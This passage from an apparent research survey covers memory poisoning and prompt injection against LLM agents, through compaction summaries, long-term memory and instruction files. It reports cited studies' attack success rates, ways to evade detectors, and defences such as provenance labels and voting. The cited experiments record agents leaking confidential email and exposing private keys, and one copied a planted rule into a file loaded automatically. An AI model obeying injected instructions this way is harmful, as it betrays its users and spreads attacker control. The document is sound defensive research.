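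Ye and colleagues found that a model may ignore the tags around a passage, but in Dabirsiaghi's tests, tags with separate role fields prevented misattribution in all 60 trials. The attack relied on imitating a label, however, and Dabirsiaghi did not test text designed to exploit the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

Once the false approval was in the summary, agents treated it much like a real one. Dabirsiaghi gave a new agent summaries of short and long conversations and counted how often it ran the attacker's command, which was harmless in the test.

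| Approval in the original conversation | About 26,000 tokens | About 263,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| False, from the attacker | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Genuine, from the user | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| None | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The agents showed no sign of being able to tell the false approvals from the genuine ones, though five runs per cell are too few to prove that the two had equal effects. The agents became more cautious after longer conversations, regardless of who had given the approval. A larger test with 48 plans per condition gave a similar result. Agents avoided a file in 98 per cent of plans when the user had declared it off limits, in 92 per cent when the attacker had, and in 6 per cent when nobody had.

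Dabirsiaghi also tested the complete attack in pi. The agent read the hostile document and refused to run the command, but after compaction it ran the command in three of six attacked sessions. It did so in none of five matching sessions without the planted line. A sixth matching session is excluded because the agent had already run the command before compaction. If the planted line had no effect, all three successes would still fall in the attacked group by chance about one time in eight. These sessions show how the attack can unfold, but are only weak evidence of how often it works.

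The agent's earlier refusal could protect it if the summary preserved the reasons. In another experiment, Dabirsiaghi put the agent's own detailed objections into the conversation. The summary still recorded the false approval in 27 of the 30 trials that included one, but the agent ran the command only once. The objections were more thorough than an agent's usual notes, so the protection may be weaker in practice. Even so, a summary that keeps the reasons for a refusal is safer than one that lists only decisions and next steps.

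Repeated compaction did not remove the injection. In Dabirsiaghi's 54 test chains of five successive summaries, a planted claim that was in the first summary stayed in every later one, and a claim missing from the first never appeared later. In the Compaction Cliff, by contrast, most legitimate rules vanished over five rounds. But Zerhoudi and colleagues set a tight length limit at every round, while Dabirsiaghi's summaries roughly doubled in length, so little needed to be dropped. These studies therefore do not show that injections survive compaction better than rules do.

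Telling the summariser to ignore injections helped only partly. Dabirsiaghi took such an instruction from Gemini CLI and tested it on conversations joined into one string. The share of attacks that passed as user instructions fell from 53 to 46 per cent with an Anthropic model, from 83 to 62 per cent with one from OpenAI, and from 86 to 60 per cent with one from Zhipu. A program that compared each supposed user instruction with the user's actual messages flagged 77 per cent of the false ones and 2 per cent of the genuine ones. Dabirsiaghi wrote all the test attacks before building this check, so an attacker who knew about it could probably evade it more often.

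The simplest repair is to keep the role field, or to alter any imitation labels in outside text before joining the messages. This would not fully protect the library, because its program needs to distinguish a librarian's comment from a visitor's, and a role field that marks both as feedback would not do so. Even a correct summary might include only that commenters want the shop link to stay, omitting that the demand came from one visitor and that the library never agreed to it.

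Summaries don't always help the attacker: the attack in *Zombie Agents* succeeded much less often when agents condensed what they stored.

### Summaries that outlast the session

Compaction normally affects only the current session, but some services also save a summary for later ones. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research group Unit 42, demonstrates an attack on one such service, Amazon Bedrock Agent. An attacker tricks a user into having the agent open a malicious web page. The page's content causes the agent to include the attacker's instructions in its summary of the session, which the service then stores in the agent's memory.

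In later sessions, the service inserts the stored summary into the prompts that direct the agent's work. This moves the attacker's text from a web page, which the agent should treat as data, to a part of the input that guides its actions. The attack works only if the developer has enabled memory. One demonstration isn't enough to estimate its success rate. If the library stored a summary of this year's loop and used it to begin next year's, the visitor's instruction could return in round 1, before anyone had commented on the new page.

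## Poisoning of long-term memory

A summary saved from one session to the next is one form of long-term memory. Other forms include notes that a model keeps about its users, records of past tasks, and instruction files that a coding agent loads at startup. If B is the memory store and R(q, B) is whatever reaches the model from it for task q, the loop becomes

yₜ = M(s ‖ q ‖ R(q, B) ‖ Hₜ)

A cap shortens Hₜ but leaves R(q, B) unchanged. Even a new conversation with no history starts with whatever the program takes from B.

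Suppose the library's model can save notes on the library's page design preferences. In round 3, it reads the planted comment and saves a note that the library wants the shop link on every page. The cap later removes the comment, but the note stays in long-term memory. When a librarian starts a new loop for a page on children's reading, the model looks up its notes on page design, finds this one and adds the link.

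### Write, retrieve, act

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines cross-session stored prompt injection by three conditions. The system must write the attacker's text, or a paraphrase of it, into a store that outlasts the session. A later session must retrieve that text into the model's input, and the text must then change the agent's behaviour in the direction the attacker wanted. The name comes from stored cross-site scripting, an older attack in which a website saves an attacker's code and later serves it to other visitors.

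If n attempts lead to w writes, r retrievals and a harmful actions, the overall success rate is

a/n = (w/n) × (r/w) × (a/r)

Xie and colleagues measured each factor in 486 cases, using a simulated agent modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. After the first session, they discarded the conversation but kept the stored files and memories, then gave the agent an ordinary request in a new session. On average across five models, the agent wrote the text in 77.4 per cent of attempts, retrieved 86.3 per cent of what it had written and acted on 64.6 per cent of what it had retrieved. The overall success rate was 41.9 per cent. The table shows results for four of the models in the online-shopping tasks.

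| Model | Written | Retrieved, if written | Acted on, if retrieved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.4% | 84.6% | 88.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |

GLM-5.1 and Llama have similar overall rates, but GLM rarely stored the attacker's text and obeyed it every time it was retrieved, while Llama stored nearly all of it and then ignored most of it. If an attacker found a more reliable way to get text stored, GLM's overall rate could rise to about 93 per cent, but Llama's would hardly change.

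### What the attacker can reach

How hard the first step is depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who can write directly to the store can skip it. AgentPoison (2024), an early attack on agents' memories and knowledge bases, assumed this kind of access. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, criticise the assumption because it does not hold for many real systems.

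The MINJA attack (2025) requires only an ordinary user account on an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker's queries lead the agent to record a false association, which the agent later uses to answer another user's question. An attacker with even less access, like the library's commenter, can only influence a document the system reads, such as a web page, an email or a comment.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) re-examined MINJA under more realistic conditions in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They report that MINJA originally got the poisoned record stored over 95 per cent of the time and had an attack success rate of over 70 per cent on most datasets, but that most of those tests began with very little in memory. Their own agent answered hospital staff's questions about patient records, and the attack aimed to make it answer a question about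 one patient with another patient's data.

With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates dropped to 6.67 per cent and zero.

The agent retrieved the entries whose wording was closest to the new question. Genuine entries mentioned only the correct patient, so they tended to match better than poisoned entries that mentioned both patients. Doubling the number of planted queries from two to four made no significant difference. On GPT-4o-mini, the injection rate fell from 100 to about 27 per cent. On Llama, it stayed near 100 per cent, so Llama accepted the poisoned entries but followed the correct examples.

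The test used one pair of patients and two models from 2024, and six entries are far fewer than a hospital would accumulate. The result still shows that MINJA's original figures should not be applied to a memory already in use. The protection also depends on having genuine entries about the same subject, so a memory full of notes on opening hours might do little to stop a planted note about links.

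### Documents that write to memory

Dash and colleagues describe four ways for text from a document to enter an agent's memory. The agent can obey an explicit instruction to remember something, save information because its developer told it to keep whatever seems useful, write to memory during compaction, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. The text has to look like a command only in the first case.

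The tests covered 3,240 cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, another agent with long-term memory. Both used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the differences came from the agents' design. OpenClaw stored the attacker's text in 34.3 per cent of cases on average and Hermes in 66.7 per cent. In a later session, the stored text affected OpenClaw's behaviour 17.4 per cent of the time and Hermes's 64.7 per cent. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall attack success rate of about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for Hermes. This difference is roughly eightfold, compared with a twofold difference in how often the agents stored the text.

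Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The two differed most on false information that looked like an ordinary fact and contained no command, which Hermes stored in 64.5 per cent of cases and OpenClaw in 8.3 per cent.

Detectors for prompt injection also have trouble with such text. Dash and colleagues tested four, and the best, PromptArmor, caught 84 per cent of attacks with visible signs, such as commands or heavy repetition, but only 43 per cent of those that read like legitimate content. Some of the test material reached the agents in a block labelled as untrusted external data, so the agents may have been more careful than they would be in use.

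An attacker who refines the text can do much better. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used one model to write candidate attacks and another to criticise the failures, until they had a template that worked with many documents and goals. They tested it on 700 combinations of document and goal. Some goals were to plant false preferences or beliefs about the user that would change the assistant's answers, and others were to change what an agent did with its tools.

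The table shows how often six models wrote these memories with their own memory tools, and how often they then used them in a later, related task. The researchers measured use only where the memory was already in the model's input.

| Model | Preference or belief: written | Preference or belief: used | Agent action: written | Agent action: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
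| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had by far the lowest rate of writing poisoned memories for agent actions, but it still used 60 per cent of such memories once they were in its input. Its protection therefore came mostly from not writing them, and would be lost if someone else copied a bad entry into its memory or a different model wrote one there.

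The program around the model also affected how much was saved. When a separate memory manager decided what to save, every model's writing rate fell. For false preferences and beliefs, it fell from 99.8 to 75.0 per cent with GPT-5.5 and from 64.2 to 13.6 per cent with Claude. GPT-5.5 also stored less when the researchers gave it the document format and memory instructions typical of Claude or Gemini.

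Pulipaka and colleagues measured the later steps on samples of equal size for each model, because Claude had stored too few memories about agent actions to give a reliable result. This makes the models easier to compare, but multiplying the rates for the separate steps does not give the overall rate. For agent actions, GPT-5.4's rates for writing, retrieval and use multiply to about 79 per cent, but the highest overall rate they report for any model is 66 per cent. One possible reason is that the memories in the later tests differed from those each model would have written itself. For related tasks, the overall rates ranged from 41.0 to 73.9 per cent for preferences and beliefs, and from 3.0 to 66.0 per cent for agent actions.

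### Finding the entry again

A stored instruction has no effect until it reaches the model. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, a separate model chose which memories to retrieve. It selected the planted memory 90 to 98 per cent of the time when the new task was related to the attacker's goal, but only 3 to 18 per cent when it was not. An attacker can make retrieval more likely by wording the memory to resemble questions the user will probably ask.

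Some programs always load certain files instead of selecting which text to retrieve. Xie and colleagues found that text in these files reached the model every time, while text that the agent had to search for reached it about half the time. When it didn't, the agent had usually never run a search. For the library, a note in a file that the program loads for every page would be more dangerous than the same note in a searchable archive.

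*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) compared five memory systems. It put an attacker's instruction into one tool result, then had the agent work through a series of ordinary tasks, each in a new session. The agent wrote to memory after every task. The table covers 93 of these series, run with GPT-5.6-Luna. The last column shows the effect of text that an automated search adapted to each memory system.

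| Memory system | What it stores | Runs that stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Affected by the adapted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | Memory in several tiers | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
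| Memora | Linked facts and past episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Four of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, yet it affected between 7.8 and 21.0 per cent of later tasks, depending on the system. Graphiti's rate was low because of how it retrieved memories. In one run that the researchers inspected, it had saved the attacker's text word for word, but its search returned short facts that left the text out. In Letta, the adapted text raised the retrieval rate only from 65 to 72 per cent, but it raised the share of retrievals that led to a harmful action from 24 to 64 per cent.

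An agent that did not obey the text at first could still obey it later, as with the sleeper attacks described earlier. With Graphiti, the agent obeyed the adapted text immediately in 4.3 per cent of runs, but obeyed it in at least one later task in 30.1 per cent.

The instruction also spread within the store. An agent that retrieved the instruction and obeyed it then recorded what it had done, and that record could contain the instruction again, a form of re-entry through memory. Yang and colleagues left retrieved text out of these records, so new copies could come only from the agent's own words and actions or from its tools' output. With the adapted text, between 37 and 63 per cent of the retrievals that contained the instruction, depending on the memory system, included at least one of these later copies, which would have remained even if the original entry had been deleted.

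The attack was weaker when memory already held a lot of harmless material, consistent with Sunil and colleagues' result. Yang and colleagues loaded each system with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before the attack, then ran longer series of tasks from several domains. Retrieval and harmful actions fell in all five systems compared with the same series without the conversations. Letta still stored the instruction in 96 per cent of runs, but it had no later effect in any of them.

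The results for Memora were less reassuring. Only 5.3 per cent of later tasks went wrong, but 45.2 per cent of runs contained at least one failure. The second figure is more relevant when the concern is a single leaked document.

### Stored but not always obeyed

Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, examined what models do with an instruction after storing it. In the first of four sessions, the agent looked up its organisation's compliance rules and saved any it found. One was a fake rule to send outgoing email to an outside address. Two unrelated sessions followed, and in the fourth a user asked the agent to draft a project update. Leong tested 29 hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, at least ten times each. Seven models sent confidential material to the attacker in at least 90% of runs, and 11 more did so less often.

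GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did so in 40 runs each, but they sent almost no email of any kind, because the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agent to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked the material in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6. A model can therefore store an instruction without acting on it, and may still follow it when the next task gives it the opportunity. A low rate is weak evidence of resistance unless the test task calls for the kind of action the attacker wants.

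These tests favour the attacker at the first step, because the user asked the agent to save rules and two of the three documents in the collection were malicious. The results are therefore better evidence of what follows a successful write than of how often writes succeed.

Leong also tried removing the tool that reads stored facts, which stopped the attack on eight of nine locally run models. In further tests, three hosted models without the tool found the attacker's document again in the organisation's files, so attacks on them still succeeded 32.5 to 97.5 per cent of the time. Clearing a memory can fail in the same way if the document that poisoned it is still available.

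In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) put malicious rules directly into the files that coding agents treat as standing instructions, instead of getting the agents to write them there. The researchers then gave the agents ordinary requests. The table shows how many times out of ten each model followed the planted rule.

| Model and agent | Expose a private key | Install an outdated package | Recommend a particular credit card |
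|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 0 | 8 | 10 |

No model was safest on every goal. Each rule was in a different file, so the columns do not show which goal is hardest to resist in general. GPT-5.2's zero for the package is also misleading, like the zeros in Leong's draft-only test, because the model accepted the rule as legitimate but did not run the installation itself. In one case, it told the user to do the installation and copied the rule into the file that the agent loads automatically, where later sessions were more likely to follow it.

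A model could refuse a planted rule and still leave it in memory. In longer tests with two planted rules, Opus 4.7 carried out the attacker's demands least often, at 18.3 per cent, yet both rules were still in the files after 93.3 per cent of its runs. It often recognised the credit-card rule as an injection, but asked the user's permission to delete it. GPT-5.2 obeyed slightly more often, at 22.5 per cent, but both rules remained after only 23.3 per cent of its runs. Caution about editing a user's files is reasonable, but it leaves the rule in place for the next session, which may use a weaker model.

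An attack can also become more effective because of what the agent wrote earlier. Haiku 4.5 added the code that exposed the key in 6 of 10 first sessions and 10 of 10 second sessions. Gadgil and colleagues explain that in the second session the model could see a file that already contained the code, which made the rule look like an established convention. The evidence for this increase is modest. Haiku averaged 70 per cent across the paper's four sets of ten first sessions, and at that rate ten out of ten would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

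### After harmless sessions

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* found that ordinary use does not reliably clear a poisoned memory, and later results are mixed. In a small controlled test, *MemHarmBench* placed up to four unrelated work sessions between the attack and the task it was meant to affect. The share of cases in which Claude Code followed the planted rule fell by only 5 percentage points with each of two models. In some cases, the attack had no effect immediately afterward but did have one four sessions later.

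Over the much longer series in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the attack's persistence depended on the memory system. In four of the five systems, the share of affected tasks was lower more than 30 sessions after the attack than in the first ten. In Letta it stayed at around 15 per cent throughout, probably because Letta keeps some of its memory permanently in the model's input, and instructions that reached that section tended to stay there. Yet Letta was also the system in which earlier conversations blocked the attack completely, because a full memory seems to have kept new instructions out.

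### Where the benchmarks disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the phrase "attack success rate", which these sources use for different steps of the attack.

| Source | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Cases in which the text entered memory | 34.3% for OpenClaw, 66.7% for Hermes |
| Yang and colleagues | Runs in which the agent obeyed as soon as the text arrived | 21.0–25.3% before adaptation |
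| *MemHarmBench* | Later decisions that followed a rule the agent had retained | 59.4–76.4% for indirect injections |
| Gadgil and colleagues | Sessions in which the agent obeyed a rule already in its files | 23.3–63.3%, depending on the model |
| Xie and colleagues | Attempts that succeeded at every step | 41.9% on average |

The *MemHarmBench* figures are the easiest to misread because they exclude every case in which the agent did not retain the rule. In the first session, the agent was also asked to adopt a working convention and given a second chance if it had not saved one. In a separate test with Claude Haiku 5.5 that counted all cases, Claude Code retained a rule from an image on a web page in 52.5 per cent of cases and later followed it in 40.0 per cent.

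The same benchmark measured whether the user would notice anything wrong. In 55.7 per cent of the cases where the agent had retained the rule, it made the attacker's choice, finished the user's task and showed no odd behaviour. For example, an expense summary could be complete and well written but name the wrong company as the recipient of a payment.

Researchers do disagree about how easily outside text can corrupt what an agent stores. Gadgil and colleagues say that it rarely makes an agent overwrite its own instruction files, while Pulipaka and colleagues got false memories written up to 99.8 per cent of the time. Gadgil and colleagues relied on informal attempts that they abandoned early, and they targeted files that agents seem to treat as privileged. Pulipaka and colleagues used refined attacks on a tool built to save facts about the user. An instruction file may well be harder to poison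 than a store of user preferences, but neither group tried equally strong attacks on both.

The benchmarks also differ on whether the model or the agent software matters more. In *MemHarmBench*, switching between OpenClaw and Claude Code changed the rate by 12.5 to 17 percentage points, while switching between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed it by about 3 points at most. In Gadgil and colleagues' tests, the rate of exposing a key ranged from 0 to 80 per cent across two models inside Claude Code. The attacks' goals may explain the difference. *MemHarmBench* mostly asked for ordinary business decisions, which neither model had much reason to refuse, whereas newer models may have learned not to expose a private key.

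Results varied most for planted preferences. Only 6.8 per cent of Xie and colleagues' attempts to plant one succeeded, compared with 73.6 per cent for false facts and 35.5 per cent for changed actions. Pulipaka and colleagues' models, however, used false preferences and beliefs 42 to 85 per cent of the time in related conversations. The difference probably depends on which existing criteria the planted preference has to override. Xie and colleagues' agents already had criteria for making each choice, and over half of the failures after retrieval happened because the agent kept to them. Gadgil and colleagues' workspace also contained a rule to stay neutral between brands, which Opus 4.7 cited when it rejected the credit-card instruction. An existing rule against shop links could therefore protect the library's memory as well as its current page, provided that the model receives the rule together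 with the memory.

### Attacks on deployed assistants

Pulipaka and colleagues chose some of their attacks that had already worked in the laboratory and tried them by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. Because the attacks were chosen for their earlier success, these figures are not estimates of how often an attack would succeed. In the full benchmark, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had stored only 6.5 per cent of the agent-action memories. The trial does show that the laboratory results carry over to products with their own memory features and safeguards.

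Dash and colleagues list real cases involving Google's Gemini and Microsoft Azure, alongside Unit 42's demonstration on Amazon Bedrock. Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the Gemini case in 2025. The Microsoft case comes from a February 2026 report by the company's Defender security team on what it calls AI recommendation poisoning, in which someone manipulates an assistant's memory for profit. That aim is close to what the library's commenter wants. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to get into memory, while stealing data was among the harder ones.

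Some attacks reach memory through software rather than through text the model reads. Gadgil and colleagues describe a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious code package altered Claude Code's memory files and one of its automatic scripts. The change affected every project on the machine and survived restarts. Anthropic blocked that route in version 2.1.50. Gadgil and colleagues also cite a report by the security company Snyk on a campaign that used malicious skills, published on the site ClawHub, to poison agents' memory files. These attackers can write to memory directly, so a model's refusal to save suspicious text offers no protection.

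A patch can stop new injections from reaching memory by the same route, but it does not necessarily remove what is already stored there. If the library fixed its comment form, the note about the shop link would still be in memory.

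## Choosing what to carry by its source

A history cap selects text by age, and a memory search selects it by its relevance to the current task. Neither can reliably separate the librarian's ban on shop links from the visitor's demand for one, because both comments concern links and they arrived one round apart. But the comments have different authors, and a program can record this with a provenance label, which marks a piece of text with its source and how far the library trusts that source.

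The library can easily label each comment when it arrives if its staff log in to comment and the public use an open form. Deciding what the program should do with the labels is harder.

### Four rules for an email assistant

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested four rules on a simulated email assistant with long-term memory. The attacker sends the user one email, and its hidden instruction enters the assistant's memory when the assistant reads the inbox. Much later, the user mentions something sensitive, such as their health or taxes, and the instruction makes the assistant send that message to the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if all the personal details in the message reached the attacker.

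Each rule interferes with writing, retrieval or action, the three steps of any attack through stored memory:

1. Store only user messages. The program saves what the user typed and discards the assistant's replies and its tools' output, so the attacker's email never enters memory.
2. Store nothing after untrusted input. Once the assistant opens the inbox, the program stops writing to memory for the rest of the session.
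3. Limit the length of each entry. The program cuts entries to 80 characters, which tends to separate the attacker's command from the condition that triggers it.
4. Label text and block risky actions. Reading the inbox marks the session as tainted, and everything the assistant saves in that session carries the same label. A later session that retrieves a labelled entry becomes tainted too, and the program refuses to send email from a tainted session.

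The assistant used one of four types of memory. A sliding window held the conversation history and dropped the oldest text when full. A searchable store cut past conversations into short chunks and retrieved the eight closest to the user's message. Mem0 extracted facts and retrieved ten. The last was an explicit list that the assistant edited and the program loaded in full every turn.

Das and colleagues tailored the attack email to each defence. For every combination of topic, memory type and rule, an automated search generated eight new variants at a time, tested them, and refined the best for up to 40 iterations. They then tested the winning email three times on each of four new cases. The table gives the attack success rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions, with each rate covering 60 runs across five topics.

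| Rule | Sliding window | Searchable store | Mem0 | Explicit list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| Only user messages | 5% | 5% | 10% | Not applicable |
| Nothing after untrusted input | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 80-character limit | Not applicable | 30% | 20% | 85% |
| Label and block | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three source-based rules all worked far better than the length limit, which had no effect on the explicit list. On GPT-5-mini, all three reduced the success rate to zero. The small differences between them mean little, since 5 per cent is only three runs in 60.

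The 100 per cent figure for the sliding window depends partly on the order of the harmless sessions. When the researchers put them in 20 different random orders, the attack reached 100 per cent in 14 and did much worse in the other six. The window may also still have held the email after 100 sessions, because it drops text only when it is full. The figure therefore shows that a long window is dangerous, but it doesn't show that this attack would survive a three-round cap.

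### What the rules broke

To measure the cost, Das and colleagues gave the assistant seven types of harmless task, from recalling a fact to answering an email with information from an earlier session. They reported both the ordinary average and the harmonic mean. If u₁ to u₇ are the success rates for the seven types, the harmonic mean is

H = 7 / (1/u₁ + 1/u₂ + … + 1/u₇)

A very low success rate has a very large reciprocal, so one bad result pulls the harmonic mean down. With the searchable store, for example, keeping only user messages cut the assistant's success at recalling its own earlier suggestions from 95 to 25 per cent. If the other six task types stayed at 100, the ordinary average would be 89 and the harmonic mean 70, which are the published figures. If one type falls to zero, so does the harmonic mean, but the ordinary average can still be as high as 86. A harmonic mean near zero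 therefore shows that users can no longer do at least one kind of task.

| Rule, with the searchable store | Average | Harmonic mean | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 | None |
| Only user messages | 89 | 70 | Recalling the assistant's own suggestions |
| Nothing after untrusted input | 71 | 0 | Recalling anything from a session that read the inbox |
| 80-character limit | 89 | 88 | Small losses across several types |
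| Label and block | 71 | 0 | Sending email after reading the inbox |

With the sliding window, the harmonic mean was zero even without a defence. The ordinary average was 86, which is what six perfect scores and one zero would give. The zero was probably for recalling facts from about a million tokens earlier, because the window would have dropped them. On top of this loss from truncation, keeping only user messages lowered the average to 75, and each of the two stricter source-based rules lowered it to 57.

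Labelling may hurt task performance more than these averages suggest. One task type was to write a reply that combined the inbox's contents with facts from earlier sessions. The rule should have blocked that reply, but an average of 71 allows at most two complete failures among the seven types, and the paper names two other types that failed. Either the scoring accepted an unsent reply or the rule did not block it.

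The best rule depends on what the assistant is for. Das and colleagues found that storing nothing after untrusted input suited users who mostly wanted the assistant to remember things, while keeping only user messages suited those who mostly wanted it to handle email.

### What the zero guarantees

The attack's 0 per cent success rate under labelling can be proved. Suppose the attack succeeds. Then the program sent the email, which it does only if the session is untainted. But the assistant had saved the instruction after reading the inbox, so that entry had a label, and retrieving it would have tainted the session. This is a contradiction, so the attack fails, however persuasive the instruction is.

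The proof holds only if the label follows the text everywhere. Das and colleagues exclude cases where an assistant rewrites tainted material into an entry that the program leaves unlabelled, or where data leaks through the inputs to a tool that the program still allows. The guarantee also covers only the actions that the program blocks. A false fact in memory could still distort an answer, and a shop link can do harm by appearing on the library's page, even if the model sends nothing.

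Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, tackle the rewriting problem by recording the ancestry of every memory entry. When the model writes a new entry, the program lists the older entries that were in its input and scores each one's influence from 0 to 1. Every entry also has a risk level, from 0 for trusted text to 3 for outside text. With L for the risk level, w(p, c) for the influence of parent p on new entry c, and τ for a threshold, the new level is

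L(c) = max { L(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

The new entry takes the worst level among the parents that clearly influenced it. If the library's own model summarized the visitor's comment, the summary would still have the visitor's level.

In scripted tests of three attacks, checking who had signed each entry stopped one of them, and tracking ancestry stopped all three. The script made the agent carry out every attack that reached it, so these tests checked the rule's logic, not how a real model behaves. In a live test, GPT-5.3-Codex summarised a hostile document in one session and used the summary in the next. It tried to send the attacker's email in 5 of 20 undefended trials, and the defence let none through. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small.

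The influence score is the weak point because a new entry counts as trusted if no parent scores above the threshold. An attacker could therefore try to make the scoring model underrate the hostile text's influence. Repeated rewriting could also remove the label without any manipulation of the score. In one scripted series, the score began at 0.9 and fell by 30 per cent with each rewrite. By the fifth it was 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would have dropped the label. Giving full weight to everything in the input avoids this, and Ouyang and Hou used that setting in their main comparison. But in the library's loop it would label every version from the second onwards, because the model's input always includes public comments.

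### Genuine entries with hostile content

A program can also use a secret key to sign every entry it writes, and ignore entries without a valid signature. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, tested this on an assistant that answered questions about a company's policies. When the attacker wrote false policies directly into the database, signatures cut the attack success rate from at least 93 per cent to zero. When the false entries came through the agent's normal saving process, they had valid signatures, and the rate stayed at or above 93 per cent. The library has this second problem, because the planted comment came through the proper form.

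To limit such attacks, Sharma added a vote. The program retrieves the 20 most relevant entries and answers the question five times, each time from a random five of the 20. A second model classifies the answers, and the majority wins. One poisoned entry has a 25 per cent chance of being in any sample, and the attacker needs it in at least three of the five. The chance of that is

δ = P(X ≥ 3), with X ~ Binomial(5, 0.25) ≈ 10.4%

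The defence is certified because the attack cannot succeed more often than δ if only one of the 20 entries is poisoned. In tests, the attack succeeded in 8.0 per cent of 450 trials. When the attacker used ordinary requests to make the agent write the false entry itself, the vote cut the success rate from 65.3 to 5.3 per cent. But the bound rises to 40 per cent with two poisoned entries and 68 per cent with three. The method also needs ten model calls per question instead of one, and accuracy on harmless questions fell from 90 to 85 per cent.

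A-MemGuard, an existing defence without a guarantee, let through 17 of the same 450 attacks (3.8 per cent), compared with 36 for the defence that has one. That gap is larger than chance would usually produce, although Sharma calls the two results comparable. But A-MemGuard falls back on what the model knows without its memory, which would rarely include a company's own rules, so it may also have given fewer useful answers.

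The library could borrow the voting method by drafting each version five times from different samples of comments and keeping only the changes that most drafts shared. The planted link would rarely survive, but neither would a note on wheelchair access if only one visitor had asked for it. Voting suits questions with one right answer better than it suits suggestions, which can be good even if only one person makes them.

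### Letting a model judge the source

Some systems ask a model to estimate how trustworthy a source is. Torres and colleagues built a defence of this kind, AM-Sentry, for assistants that handle email and calendars. It has three policies for saving text and an optional screen for text that the assistant retrieves. The loosest policy only asks a model whether the text will be useful. The middle one also calculates a vulnerability score,

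V = type × (1 − origin)

and rejects anything that scores 0.6 or more. Instructions have a type value of 1.0, contact details 0.1 and facts 0. Origin runs from 1.0 for the user to 0.2 for an untrusted email.

An instruction from an untrusted email scores 0.8, so the policy rejects it. New contact details from the same email score only 0.08, even if they redirect a colleague's messages to an attacker, as in the researchers' example of their attack. A harmful fact scores zero whatever its source. These values help explain why the middle policy still saved 70 to 84 per cent of the attacks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the library's page, it would tend to reject the visitor's request for larger type as an untrusted instruction and accept a false closing time as a fact.

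The strictest policy uses seven checks, then asks a second model whether the attacker has manipulated the first. Under this policy, three of the four models stored an average of 15 per cent of the attacks, compared with about 98 per cent without a defence. Llama 3.1 8B could not apply the checks reliably and stored 77 per cent. With the retrieval screen added, fewer than 12 per cent of attacks succeeded from start to finish on the other three models, and about 20 per cent did on Llama. The assistants answered harmless questions nearly as accurately as before.

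These attackers did not know about the defence, whereas the attacks in *Trojan Hippo Bench* adapted to each rule, so the two sets of results are not comparable. When Torres and colleagues asked a model to look for injections, it caught 85 per cent of those phrased as commands but only 6 per cent of those phrased as facts or polite requests. A model that estimates the source from the text could make similar mistakes. The library's program does not need to estimate the source, because each comment arrives through a known form.

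### Costs when nobody attacks

Most of the text a defence examines is harmless. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the drawbacks of four simple defences on five long conversations without attacks, using 255 questions and three runs of each set-up. A search for typical injection phrases never blocked anything. A model that checked for suspicious turns blocked 0.4 per cent of turns and used 1.5 per cent more tokens.

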